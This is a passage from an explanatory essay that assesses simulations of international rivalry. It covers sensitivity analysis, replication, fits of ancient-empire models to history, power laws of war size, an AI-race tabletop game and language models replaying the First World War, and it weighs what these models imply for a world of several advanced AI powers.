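The paper's ranges for its settings may partly explain why most of its simulated worlds stayed as they were. The paper reports that predators in Cederman's version attacked when they had more than three times a neighbour's resources. It defines its own attack threshold as a ratio of resources too, but the sample of settings it prints has thresholds from 20 to 207. If those figures are plain ratios, a predator needed at least twenty times its neighbour's resources before it would start a war. The paper doesn't explain the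 range.

The 110 settings are also a small sample of the possibilities. If each of thirteen numbers could only be low or high, there would be 8,192 combinations, and 110 settings could cover just over 1% of them. With three levels for each number, there would be about 1.6 million combinations, and testing them all would take 16 million runs at ten runs each.

### Finding the numbers that matter

The simplest way to test whether a number matters is to change it and leave everything else alone, but this can miss numbers that matter only in combination. Suppose that hegemony requires both a low attack threshold and weak defences, and the modeller starts with a high threshold and strong defences. Changing either one alone does not produce hegemony, so she would conclude that neither matters, although together they decide the outcome.

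Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the numbers together over their whole ranges. A widely used method, due to the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each parameter. *SSRCA* (2025), a paper on sensitivity analysis for agent-based models, uses the version called the total-effect index, which includes a parameter's interactions with the others. It can be written as

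S = E[Var(Y | all other parameters)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the output, here 1 for hegemony and 0 for anything else. The modeller holds the other parameters fixed and measures how much Y varies as the one parameter changes. She averages this over the possible values of the others and divides by the total variance of Y.

In the example, suppose each of the two parameters is equally likely to take either of its values. Hegemony occurs in one of the four combinations, so the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. With weak defences, the threshold decides whether Y is 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. With strong defences, the threshold makes no difference, so the variance is 0. The average of the two is 1/8, and dividing it by 3/16 gives the threshold an index of 0.67. The index for defences is the same, so both parameters matter, which the one-at-a-time test missed. The two indices add up to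 more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the parameters.

But the scores depend on the sampling, just as outcome shares do. If the modeller thinks a low threshold is rare and gives it a one-in-ten chance, the threshold's score rises to 0.95 and the score for defences falls to 0.53. The threshold then looks far more important, though the model's rules have not changed.

Computing time also limits how thoroughly researchers can check a model. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), a review, reports that researchers whose models take a lot of computation often skip sensitivity analysis or do only part of it. For one model of COVID-19 transmission, the analysis covered only two to four of the 14 parameters and still took more than 10,000 simulations. The review also mentions a method that wrongly attributed random variation to the parameters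 in models that involve chance, as most simulations of states do. Simulations of states are usually much smaller than biological ones, though, so computing time is a weaker excuse for skipping the analysis.

An index also doesn't show where a model's behaviour changes. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends other tools that locate these points and group settings that behave alike. In the invented model above, such a tool would find the boundary at 2, which is more useful to know than the threshold's share of the variance. Grouping matters because very different settings can give almost identical outcomes, as Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer sometimes found when they varied the thirteen numbers. This is called equifinality, where different mechanisms or settings produce the same pattern, and it means that nobody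 can work back from the outcome to the settings.

All of these methods work best with numbers. Rules and shapes are harder to sample because there is no natural list of every possible rule of war. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer kept Cederman's rules fixed and said that a more elaborate study might vary them too.

### Building the same model twice

A published description can leave out choices that affect the result, and one way to find them is to have someone else build the model from the description. Zhou He (2026), in *VISA*, writes that two readers routinely reconstruct different models from the same documentation. He cites a comparison by Axtell and colleagues of independent versions of one model, whose numbers often differed even when the versions broadly agreed. The differences came from the order in which actors moved, the handling of the edges and the precision of the arithmetic. The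 first two are choices about the model's rules and shape that a reader might never think to ask about.

Accounts of Cederman's model differ on the size of its grid. Lazer describes 20 by 20 states, while Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer describe 10 by 10. Cederman's book may contain more than one version, but neither account mentions another.

Axtell and colleagues distinguished three degrees of agreement between models. Numerical identity means that the same settings produce identical outputs. Distributional equivalence means that the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence, the weakest, means only that inputs affect outputs in the same way. For instance, stronger defences might make hegemony more likely in both models.

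Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* how hard the stronger degrees of replication can be to reach. They tried to rebuild an influential 2016 model by Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman, in which simple automated traders buy and sell a single asset on one or two exchanges. The published description left out details, and code that Wah and Wellman had released with a later paper did not reproduce the published numbers either. The original study ran 50,000 simulations for each experiment, so chance did not explain the mismatch. By combining the paper and the code, the team reached relational equivalence on most measures, but distributional agreement failed wherever information between the exchanges was delayed.

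The most worrying result came from a single rule, a "greedy strategy" that the traders follow, which the team found could be read in another way. Under that reading, splitting trade between two exchanges shortened waiting times in every experiment and made traders better off in most, and many of the original paper's qualitative conclusions changed. Trading is far from war between states, but the models are of the same type, and a rule about when a state attacks is just as easy to read in two ways.

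Some attempts go better. In *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (2025), Grimm, Berger, Calabrese and colleagues had researchers rewrite the descriptions of 18 models in a standard format and then program them again. Grimm and his colleagues counted 15 of the replications as successes, although reproducing one main result was enough to count.

Zhou He proposes a stricter remedy. He describes a model in eight linked tables, and a program checks them against nineteen consistency rules, such as that the schedule must cover every action. Two of his three test models could be rebuilt in another programming language from the tables alone. The third depended on a commercial software library and on data he could not get.

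Language models may make such rebuilding easier. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the data and methods descriptions from 48 social-science papers, but not the original code or results. The agents largely recovered the published findings, though performance varied widely and some failures came from gaps in the papers. The papers analysed data rather than running simulations, and the researchers had picked ones that humans had already reproduced.

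A team that rebuilt a model exactly would also copy its arbitrary choices, such as the tribute of 250 in the tribute model.

### Comparing models, and trusting directions more than shares

Masad's *Agents in Conflict* took two established models of international conflict and changed only how states make decisions, so any difference in the results had to come from that change. It then compared each version with historical data. In one model, states that were not fully rational explained events about as well as purely rational ones. In the other, a version inspired by Thomas Schelling's ideas about coercion did better than the original. Where data exist, this method can favour one decision rule over another, but it can also end in a tie.

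Jehn's Existential Crunch essay presents hydrology as an example to follow. Hydrologists build models from interchangeable parts, so they can replace one component, such as how water soaks into the ground, and see what changes. One project put 47 established models into a single framework. Jehn knew of only a handful of models of whole societies and did not expect a similar project soon. A smaller version would still help here. For example, researchers could add Cederman's alliances to Kuperman's map of states with costly borders to test whether alliances still help a hegemon when size is a burden.

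Agreement between models is stronger evidence if the models differ in important ways. Ten models in which only neighbours fight may all give the same result because they share that rule.

Lazer's test of whether a lower attack threshold makes hegemony more or less common gives the most useful kind of result. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4 raises hegemony's share from 17% to 56% on the line, and also raises it on the ring. If the richest state always moves first, hegemony is certain at both thresholds, and if the poorest always moves first, it never happens at either. The percentages vary widely, but a lower threshold doesn't make hegemony less likely in any of the four versions. This is a small test, with one set of starting wealths and two thresholds.

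Some results change direction when the settings vary. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the advantage of overconfidence reverses when the attack threshold is low, which sampling only high thresholds would have missed. Cederman's surprising result that stronger defences make hegemony more likely should be tested across settings too. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer counted wars and surviving states across their 110 settings, but did not check whether that result still held.

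Even if an effect had the same direction at every setting tested, that result would cover only the features someone thought to vary. Lazer noted that Cederman's simulated world has no mountain ranges, and no sample of runs, however large, would include them.

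## Simulations fitted to the historical record

Modellers of real states can check their simulations against history, which modellers of rival AIs cannot do. They can also calibrate a simulation by choosing the numbers that bring it closest to the historical record. A close match can tempt people to trust the model's rules, and perhaps its forecasts too. A press release from NIMBioS, an American research institute, quoted the modeller Sergey Gavrilets as saying that explaining historical events "ultimately may help us predict the future".

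*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013), which Gavrilets co-authored, models where large states arose in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model is a good test case because other researchers have rebuilt it, changed one of its rules and compared it with data that the original study did not use.

### Three thousand years of empires

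Turchin's team started from the idea that intense warfare favours institutions that let large numbers of unrelated people cooperate. They argued that war became more intense as military technology, such as mounted warfare, spread from the steppe, the grassland belt of central Eurasia.

Their model divides the landmass into squares of 100 by 100 km. Each square is desert, steppe or farmland and has an average elevation, and farmland expands over time as it did historically. Every farming square starts as an independent state, and the squares next to the steppe start with military technologies. A time step lasts two years, so a full run has 1,500 steps. In each step, three things happen:

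1. Each square, in random order, attacks in a random direction. The relative size of the two states and their cooperative institutions decide the result. The attacker also tries to pass on a military technology to its target, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the attacker wins, the conquered square may lose its own culture and take over the winner's institutions, and military technology makes this more likely.
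2. Cooperative institutions appear and disappear at random in each square. They disappear more easily than they appear.
3. Some states fall apart. Large states are more likely to do so, and states with many cooperative institutions are less likely.

The team compared the output with history using "imperial density", which is how often a square belonged to a large state, meaning one that covered at least ten squares for at least a century. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the historical map explained by a straight-line fit to the simulated map. R² runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

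The full model reached 0.65. The modellers chose its parameters partly by grid search, which means trying many combinations of values and keeping the one that fits best. They scored the model on the same historical map they had used for this search. The 0.65 therefore measures how closely the model can be fitted to a known record, and the model would probably do worse at predicting history that wasn't used to fit it.

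Versions of the model with a missing part did worse still. R² was 0.48 without elevation and 0.16 without the effect of spreading military technology. When the technology started in random places or everywhere at once, the model had no predictive value. These failures are evidence in Turchin's favour. The 0.16 also suggests that little of the model's fit comes from the empty parts of the map, which any version gets right automatically because simulated states can't occupy deserts.

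Madge, Colavizza and colleagues rewrote the model from scratch in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019). The published description was not enough to do this. They had to change two parameters from their published values, one by a factor of ten, and they needed help from Turchin and from James Bennett, another modeller who had worked with the original code. The table gives R² for each era, averaged over 20 runs for the new version. The last column is for a variant they built with a different attack rule.

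| Era | Original model | Rebuilt model | Rebuilt model, attackers prefer weak neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BC | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 500 BC–AD 500 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| AD 500–1500 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

### Right about the map, wrong about the states

The rebuilt model puts large states in roughly the right places and correctly leaves a gap over the Tibetan plateau, but it does much worse at reproducing individual states. Madge and colleagues looked at the territory of the Roman Empire in AD 100 and AD 300, when one state held all of it. In the simulation, many tiny states covered the area, many of them a single square, along with an occasional large one.

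They traced this to the high rate of collapse, which is at least 5% per step for every state. At 5%, a state has about an 8% chance of surviving the 50 steps that make up a century. The average over many runs resembles history, but Madge and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect a particular simulated state to match a historical one in size, shape or lifetime.

R² is also unaffected by scale. If every square in the simulation spent exactly half as much time in a large state as it did in reality, R² would still be 1, because the fitted line can double every simulated figure.

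Madge and colleagues then tested the model against two kinds of data not used to fit it. Imperial density, summed over time, matched the historical population of cities with an R² above 0.5 in every period, rising to 0.75 for AD 1400–1500. This is the best evidence that the model captures something beyond the data it was fitted to. But cities and empires both need productive farmland, so a map of good farmland alone might match city populations quite well, and the comparison doesn't include such a map.

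The other test compared simulated attacks with a list of historical battles compiled from Wikipedia, and the match was poor. Sub-Saharan Africa had many simulated attacks but few recorded battles, though gaps in the record may explain part of the mismatch. Restricting the comparison to Europe, the Middle East and North Africa raised R² to between 0.1 and 0.4.

### When attackers choose their targets

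In the original model, a square is as likely to attack a strong neighbour as a weak one. Madge and colleagues call this unrealistic, and they tested a variant in which the chance of attacking a neighbour is inversely proportional to its power. A state whose three neighbours have powers of 1, 2 and 4 then attacks them with chances of 57%, 29% and 14%, instead of a third each.

When simulated states chose their attacks well instead of at random, large states spread quickly over nearly all the available land, including regions that had few of them in reality. R² fell in every era, from 0.66 to 0.22 in the earliest. The steppe also lost its importance. When attacks are random, large states depend on the institutions that spread with military technology, but states that choose their attacks well win so often that they grow large without this help. Scattering the technologies over random squares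 at the start hardly changed the results.

The random rule probably stands in for things the model leaves out, such as rough terrain, bad information or old friendships, which often kept real rulers from attacking the weakest neighbour. Its better fit therefore doesn't show that ancient rulers attacked at random. Madge and colleagues also don't report refitting the other parameters to the new rule, though Turchin's team had tuned them for attackers that choose blindly. Raising the rate of collapse, for example, might recover some of the lost fit.

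None of these researchers applies the result to AI, so what follows is an inference. Calibration fits a model's parameters to the behaviour of the actors in the historical record. If advanced AI systems, or governments that take their advice, choose targets much better than ancient states did, parameters fitted to ancient states will be wrong for them. The variant suggests that large powers would then spread faster and further than the fitted model implies, and that an early lead in technology would have less effect on where they arise.

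The result from Madge and colleagues' variant does not suggest that one power would win. Imperial density measures how much land large states hold, whether one state holds it or fifty do, and the paper doesn't report how many large states the variant produced. In the invented world of Johnson and colleagues, where each state attacks the neighbour it is most likely to defeat, usually only one state remained, but states there did not collapse at random.

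### Another explanation for the same map

James Bennett had already built a model of the same continents with a different cause of growth and collapse. It explained 60% of the variation in imperial density, against 65% for Turchin's. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett 2022) describes both models. To retrodict is to "predict" something that has already happened.

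Bennett's states contain farmers and a smaller class of warriors who live off the farmers' surplus. A state expands until rivals, bad land or the difficulty of supplying distant troops stop it. But its population keeps growing, and the warriors begin to compete for a fixed amount of wealth. In the 2022 version, a civil war starts when the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number the region can support, and the state splits in two. The model has no cooperative institutions that spread or disappear.

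Two quite different mechanisms therefore fit the map about equally well, so the fit is a poor guide to the cause (a problem called equifinality). The five-point difference in R² is too small to separate the models, since just rebuilding Turchin's model changed its R² for the earliest era by ten points.

Bennett criticizes both models. Turchin's assumes that the whole steppe began to exert military pressure in 1500 BC, and it reaches the right densities by generating thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the record. Bennett's own earlier model assumed that every agrarian state's military efficiency suddenly doubled in 700 BC, which did not happen, and it still failed to produce some of the largest empires, including Rome and Han China.

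In both models, large states break up from within and new ones keep forming, which matters for polarity. Neither model needs weaker states to unite against the strongest. Applying either model to powerful AIs would require saying what corresponds to a civil war or to the decay of institutions, and a fit to agrarian empires can't tell us that.

### The sizes of wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, sorted deadly conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by casualties. He counted 188 with around 1,000, 63 with around 10,000, 24 with around 100,000, 5 with around a million and 2 with around ten million. Each tenfold increase in casualties makes conflicts rarer by a roughly constant factor. This relationship, called a power law, is one of the most regular patterns in the study of war.

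Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, fitted the law to wars between states from 1820 to 1997:

P(S > s) = C × s^D,

where P(S > s) is the share of wars with more than s casualties, C is a constant and D is about −0.41. A war of at least ten times a given size is therefore about 2.6 times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line with slope D.

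Cederman suspected a process like that in a sandpile, where grains fall steadily, friction holds them in place, and built-up strain now and then causes a slide, usually small but occasionally huge. To produce something similar among states, he simulated a grid of 900 tiny states. A state attacks when it has about 2.2 times a neighbour's resources on their shared front. Conquered provinces pay taxes, but those far from the capital pay only about 20% of the full amount.

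After 500 rounds, 66 states remained in his example, in a rough balance. He then introduced a new military technology that lowers the superiority a state needs to attack and win, usually by 10%. Each state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting it in any round. Eventually, some state can conquer a neighbour. This strengthens it and weakens its victim, which changes the calculations of nearby states. States also move most of their resources to active fronts, leaving others vulnerable. The fighting usually stops soon, but sometimes it spreads across much of the map.

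The sizes of the resulting wars formed nearly a straight line on the logarithmic graph, with a slope of −0.36, close to the −0.41 for real wars. Cederman warned against reading much into this match, and his further runs show that the slope depended on how much the technology lowered the threshold. With 30 runs for each value, a 15% reduction gave a slope of −0.41, while a 5% reduction gave −0.75, which makes a war ten times larger 5.6 times rarer. Nobody has measured this reduction for real military innovations. The sizes are also in different units, since the simulation counts pairs of fighting states and the rounds they fight, not casualties.

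Cederman's lecture slides, *Emergent Structure Models*, show a later result with 218 simulated wars and a slope of −0.64. The points fall almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.99. But a graph of the share of wars above each size can only go down, so a high R² is easier to get for such a graph than for a map.

Cederman acknowledged that his model was hard to calibrate. The system had to "simmer" without boiling over, and he thought the range of parameters that produced power laws was probably too narrow. Unless some mechanism made the power law appear across a wide range of settings, he wrote, the agreement with real wars would be a "mere coincidence". Defensive alliances calmed the simulated world but prevented the large wars needed to produce the power law. His stated aim was to show that a model could generate the law at all, and his did.

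Wars of many sizes require many states, so Cederman adjusted the first 500 rounds to leave plenty of them. He also made taxes fall steeply with distance, partly to keep the system stable and multipolar. Because he set the model up to have several powers, its fit to the sizes of wars is little evidence of whether several powers can last. By round 10,000, the number of states in his example had fallen from 66 to six.

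### A rival mechanism

Pepinsky proposed a different explanation of the same law, in which one leader in each state decides on war and peace. These leaders readily fight small wars but become less willing to continue as a war grows.

He only sketched the idea, but simple arithmetic shows how it can work. Suppose leaders let a war grow tenfold 39% of the time and otherwise make peace. The table applies this rule to 97 wars of at least 1,000 casualties, the number in Cederman's data, and compares the results with the line Cederman fitted.

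| Casualties above | Wars expected from Cederman's line | Wars expected if 39% grow tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000,000 | 2 | 2 |

The last column has no map, no technology and no conquest behind it. (Pepinsky himself supposed that leaders' preferences follow a logistic distribution, an S-shaped curve. This also gives a power law for large wars if the curve applies to the logarithm of a war's size, though not if it applies to the size itself.)

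Pepinsky calls his own assumptions about leaders "wildly inaccurate" and asks whether a simulation with equally false assumptions deserves more trust because it fits. Cederman could answer that his mechanism rests on things historians do observe, such as military innovation and opportunistic conquest. That evidence is a reason to prefer his account, but the match with the power law favours neither explanation.

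In Cederman's model, wars redraw the map and the number of states falls over time. In the model with reluctant leaders, wars need not eliminate any state, and a world of 66 states could last indefinitely. Both models produce the same distribution of past war sizes but imply different futures for the number of powers, so a forecaster who checked only the sizes of wars could not choose between them.

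### The sizes of states

The distribution of territory among states bears more directly on polarity. According to slides from Cederman's course, the sizes of states' territories in 1998 roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. A few states are enormous and most are much smaller. His simulation, which by then included terrain, also produced a lognormal distribution.

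The two curves are the same type but differ in shape. The spread of the logarithms of state size is 0.79 for real states and 0.53 for simulated ones, so the simulated states are more alike in size. The slides report how well each set of data fits its own curve, but not how well the simulated sizes fit the real ones.

*A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* (2015) uses a different mechanism, in which small groups can fuse into larger ones that then spread mainly by outnumbering their opponents in war. The resulting distribution is U-shaped, with many small groups, many large ones and few in between. The paper presents this as consistent with the broad tendency for a few nations to become much larger than most.

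The sizes of real states cannot follow both a U-shaped and a lognormal distribution, but either can pass as realistic if the only test is that a few states are much bigger than the rest. Many rules in which winners grow would pass such a loose test.

### Disagreement about what happened

A modeller interested in polarity would want to match how often state systems stay divided and how often one power takes over, but scholars disagree about these frequencies. Balance-of-power theorists treated modern Europe, which stayed divided, as the normal case. The cases that Kaufman and colleagues gathered from other regions repeatedly ended in hegemony. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a journal article by an overlapping group of scholars, also tests the theory.

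The calibration can depend on which period of history the modeller treats as typical. On the five-state ring, most runs end with several surviving powers at an attack threshold of 1.5, and most end in hegemony at 1.4. A modeller who thinks modern Europe is typical would prefer 1.5, while one who thinks ancient empires are typical would prefer 1.4, and both could cite history in support.

People who agree about the events can still count them differently. China's Warring States period began, by the usual dating, in 475 BC and ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals. Qin fell in 206 BC, and the Han dynasty then ruled a mostly united China until AD 220. If each system counts once, by how it ended, this one is a clear case of hegemony. If we instead count years from 475 BC, China was divided among several powers for 94% of the time up to the fall of Qin, but only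 about 37% of the time up to the fall of the Han.

Geography might explain why some regions united and others did not, but the fits to history so far mainly concern where large states arose. Adding elevation raised the R² of Turchin's model from 0.48 to 0.65. In further tests, his team found that horse warfare and distance from the steppe were the best single predictors of imperial density. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, later compared competing explanations using statistics instead of a simulation and found that how long a region had farmed was also a predictor.

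Matching the location of empires does not explain the contrast between Europe and China, because a square in France, surrounded by rival kingdoms, can have the same imperial density as a square in a united China. Cederman's war model gives only a hint about the contrast. He thought its wars were too frequent for Europe and suggested comparing it with ancient China instead.

### A backtest on modern countries

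All the fits above concern either ancient states or the sizes of things. Poulshock (2022), in *National Power as Network Flow*, tried to follow the power of individual modern countries from year to year. In his model, power is a fluid that countries store as national wealth and pass to one another, and trade adds to a country's power while war destroys it.

The code that Poulshock published with the paper covers 193 countries. Next year's wealth is the sum of

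- 1.392 times the country's total trade this year,
- plus 1.025 times the wealth it did not put into trade or war,
- minus 30 times what other countries spent on fighting it.

A country with a wealth of 1,000 and trade of 200 would have 1.392 × 200 + 1.025 × 800, or about 1,098, after a year at peace. If an enemy spends 5 on attacking it, the country loses 150 of this and ends up with about 948.

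Poulshock then ran a backtest, which means using a model on past years as if it were forecasting them. But he had chosen the 1.392 by trying values between 1.3 and 1.5 and keeping the one with the smallest average error for 1996–2020. The 1.025, an estimate of how fast wealth grows without trade, comes from the same years. His graphs compare the model with the real wealth of countries, mostly over the same period. The simulation also receives the actual trade and military spending for each year. A real forecast from 1996 would have had to predict these too, including which countries would go to war.

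Syria's wealth was $526 billion in 1996 and $1.13 trillion in 2010, shortly before the civil war. The simulation, using the real trade figures, reached $1.05 trillion, which is 7% too low. A much simpler method, letting Syria's wealth grow at 6.5% a year, the average for all countries in the data, gives $1.27 trillion, which is 13% too high. The simulation was closer, but one country is little evidence, and the simple method needs no information about future trade.

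Poulshock also simulated a Syria without the civil war and estimated its 2020 wealth at $1.37 trillion, compared with an actual $580 billion. Nobody can check the first figure. Countries in his model follow the trade and war data they receive rather than making decisions, so the model cannot show whether rivals would unite against the strongest or submit to it.

### What a convincing test would need

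The simplest improvement is to keep some of the data out of the calibration. A researcher could fit Turchin's model to the years 1500–500 BC, fix its parameters, and score it on the next two thousand years, or fit it to one part of the landmass and test it on another. The scores would show whether the model has captured a cause or only the details of one map. Madge and colleagues took a step in this direction by using population data, but they did not hold back any part of the imperial density map itself.

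A simulation with the wrong mechanism is less likely to match several historical patterns by luck than to match one. Suppose a modeller can tune a wrong mechanism to match any one pattern half the time, while the right mechanism always matches. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the mechanism is right should be 67% confident after one match. A wrong mechanism would match five independent patterns with the same settings only about 3% of the time, so after five such matches the reader should be 97% confident.

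Bennett compares his 2022 model with six patterns in the historical record: the number of large states, their duration, their location, the speed at which they spread, the area they occupied and the total population. He reports that the model substantially accounts for all six. But the patterns are not independent. In the model, land inside a state supports three times as many people as other farmland (12 per square kilometre instead of 4 for most of the period), so if it gets the area right, it will also get much of the population right. And he arrived at the factor of three by comparing the locations of historical states with the same population estimates that he later used to judge the model.

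His model also takes several historical facts as given, including where the first states arose, when regions became more productive and when nomads invented horse cavalry. This is reasonable for a historian studying what followed from these events. A forecaster doesn't know when future inventions will arrive, so she could use such a model only to say what would happen if a given technology arrived at a given time.

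A good fit is stronger evidence for a model if serious competitors fit worse. Turchin's team showed that their model did badly when parts of it were removed, which is a useful but not very demanding test. Bennett's earlier model, a serious competitor, came within five points of theirs. A fairer comparison would tune both models equally and then test them where their predictions differ. How long states last would be a good first test, because states collapse at random in Turchin's model, while in Bennett's they collapse when there are too many warriors.

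Models can also help rule out explanations. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical methods to history, counts thirteen works whose main contribution is a formal model. It describes one of them, by Kondor and Turchin, as the clearest case of using a model to refute an explanation. They asked whether soil exhaustion could explain the population booms and busts of early farming societies, and concluded that it could not.

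## Games played by people and by language models

The model of ancient empires matched history much less closely after Madge and colleagues changed how its states choose whom to attack. Anyone who writes rules for artificial states has to decide how they make that choice, usually with little evidence. Some researchers instead let people, or more recently language models, decide whom to threaten, trust or attack. The designer still draws the map, lists the permitted moves and works out their results.

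### Seven players on the internet

The game theorists Niou and Ordeshook had already asked whether perfectly rational states that compete in their own interest, with nobody to enforce agreements, can all keep their sovereignty. In their model, each state has some of a resource, wants more of it, and can use it to help defeat others. They concluded that this kind of anarchy is stable in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one".

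The way the resource is divided can decide who survives. Suppose that any group with more than half of it can defeat the rest, and that four states hold 130, 110, 50 and 10. Any two of the three larger states have a majority together, and adding the smallest never turns a losing group into a winning one, so no state has a reason to protect it as an ally. If the four held 110, 80, 60 and 50, the smallest could give the largest a majority, so the largest would have a reason to protect it.

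In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) tested claims of this kind on people. Seven players ran rival states in a game far more complicated than the theorists' models, and he compared the distribution of power with the number of players left at the end. Like the theorists, he called a system stable if every state could guarantee its own survival, even if power shifted among them. Running the game over the internet let him complete a very large number of runs quickly. Some of his hypotheses gave clear statistical results when he tested one factor at a time, but his analysis of several factors together did not give the results he expected.

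Van Belle later used the same design to study domestic politics. In *Regime change and system stability* (2000), he found that regime changes inside states increased the threats to their survival, although he had built the game to isolate the effects of the international system. This supports Pepinsky's complaint that simulations that treat each state as a single actor leave out something important.

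### Racing for advanced AI in a tabletop game

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team commits to two policy actions that it has devised and divides its research effort among technologies, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

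*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) pools three facilitators' observations from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn, so the game ended with several powers. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which left two national blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. Facilitators almost always gave teams the explicit option of delaying deployment over safety concerns, but no team took it.

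The attacks on the leader are closer to balancing than anything in Cederman's or Axelrod's simulations. Players look ahead, while the simulated states compare present strength or follow old ties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up attacked because it expected a rival's system to threaten its existence. A model with fixed rules would include this motive only if its designer had thought of it.

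The multipolar endings are weaker evidence, because the rules help teams that are behind to catch up. Teams can build on any breakthrough that a rival makes public, and the facilitator may announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery. The game also stops once the systems are ready, so it can't show whether several of them would last.

Under another rule, each system gets its own dice roll for safety, and the story ends badly if any system fails. Having more winners therefore makes a bad ending more likely. If each system has a 20% chance of being safe, two winners are both safe only 4% of the time. Extra systems would help if people needed only one of them to be friendly.

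Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe other limits. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then reported on it, and they say they may have pushed stories in particular directions. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI strategy or AI risk, and those from the United States and Europe were less comfortable playing China.

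*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a trade-off in all such games between realism, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. Its example of a game built for analysis is the International Crisis War Game, in which experts play a national cabinet for three hours. The researchers change one part of the scenario, such as a cyber threat to nuclear command systems, and measure how the cabinets' nuclear decisions change. They use invented countries because players tend to caricature real ones. The designers of Intelligence Rising, mainly a teaching game, chose real countries and allowed players almost any action. This makes the game better at revealing moves nobody had planned for, but worse at measuring how often they would occur.

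### Language models replay the First World War

A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can replace a human player at little cost. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do this with wars. A copy of a model played each country, using a profile of its leadership, army, resources, history, policies and public mood. In each round, the copies could wait, mobilize, declare war, propose or betray alliances and treaties, make peace or send messages. Another copy, each country's "secretary", corrected moves that broke the rules or made no sense.

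The researchers simulated the outbreak of both World Wars and China's Warring States period. They disguised the countries' names and altered some facts, so that a model would be less likely to repeat history from its training data. They ran seven simulations and compared the situation in the sixth round with a Wikipedia account of events. For wars, the score is the number of pairs of enemies found in both the simulation and the historical account, divided by the number found in either. If each has five pairs and three are the same, the score is 3/7, or 43%. The table gives the average scores for the First World War.

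| Player | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78 | 55 | 92 |
| Claude 2 | 61 | 17 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-4 with real names, told to repeat history (second round) | 97 | 14 | 100 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Historically, every country in the simulation except the United States mobilized, so predicting that all eight countries mobilized would score 7/8, or 88%, without using a language model. In the Warring States simulation, all seven states mobilized historically, so the same rule would score 100%, the same as GPT-4.

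A general war broke out in every run, but which countries fought each other varied. With GPT-4 as the player, France and Germany went to war in five runs out of seven, and Britain and Germany in only one. Five out of seven is compatible with a true share between about 29% and 96%, so seven runs are too few to estimate precisely how likely a particular war was, even within the simulation.

The players did behave in ways that fixed rules rarely include. In one run, Britain accepted a non-intervention treaty with Austria-Hungary in round 2 to stay out of the conflict, then betrayed it in round 5 to support France. Hua and colleagues had listed betrayal as a possible move but had not specified when players should use it.

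GPT-4 also scored 78 for alliances in the Warring States simulation, where the researchers judged alliances against the historical league of five states against Qin. That league was an example of balancing, but it failed to stop Qin. The simulation has no conquest, so it could reproduce the league but not show whether it would save any state from being conquered.

### Has the player read the ending?

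Historical data shape a fitted simulation through its parameters, and they may shape a language model through its training text, which includes countless accounts of 1914. The model's players might then be repeating what happened in the war instead of working out what a country in that position would do. This problem, called contamination, makes a match with history much weaker evidence that the model reasons well about rivalry.

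Hua and colleagues tried to test whether the players depend on remembered history. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 invented examples from a world in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War never happened. A general war still broke out in all their simulations, which they take as a sign that the players may not depend on it.

The test is weak, however. GPT-3.5 was the model least likely to be reproducing memorized history, since it scored only 8 for declarations of war and had Britain fighting France. Contamination is a more serious worry for GPT-4, whose results looked most like history, but Hua and colleagues did not retrain that model. A hundred or so examples may also be too few to outweigh all the text about the war in a model's training data.

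In their other test, Hua and colleagues restored the real names and told the models to repeat history. All three models then scored 97 for alliances, so even GPT-3.5 could reproduce the correct ones. Scores for declarations of war were low because the models listed wars from the whole conflict, not just its first weeks. They read the difference between recitation and the disguised simulations as evidence of real reasoning. But a model can partly recognize a situation without reciting it. One country profile has the world's strongest navy, a small army and a large colonial empire, which may be recognizable as Britain even under another name.

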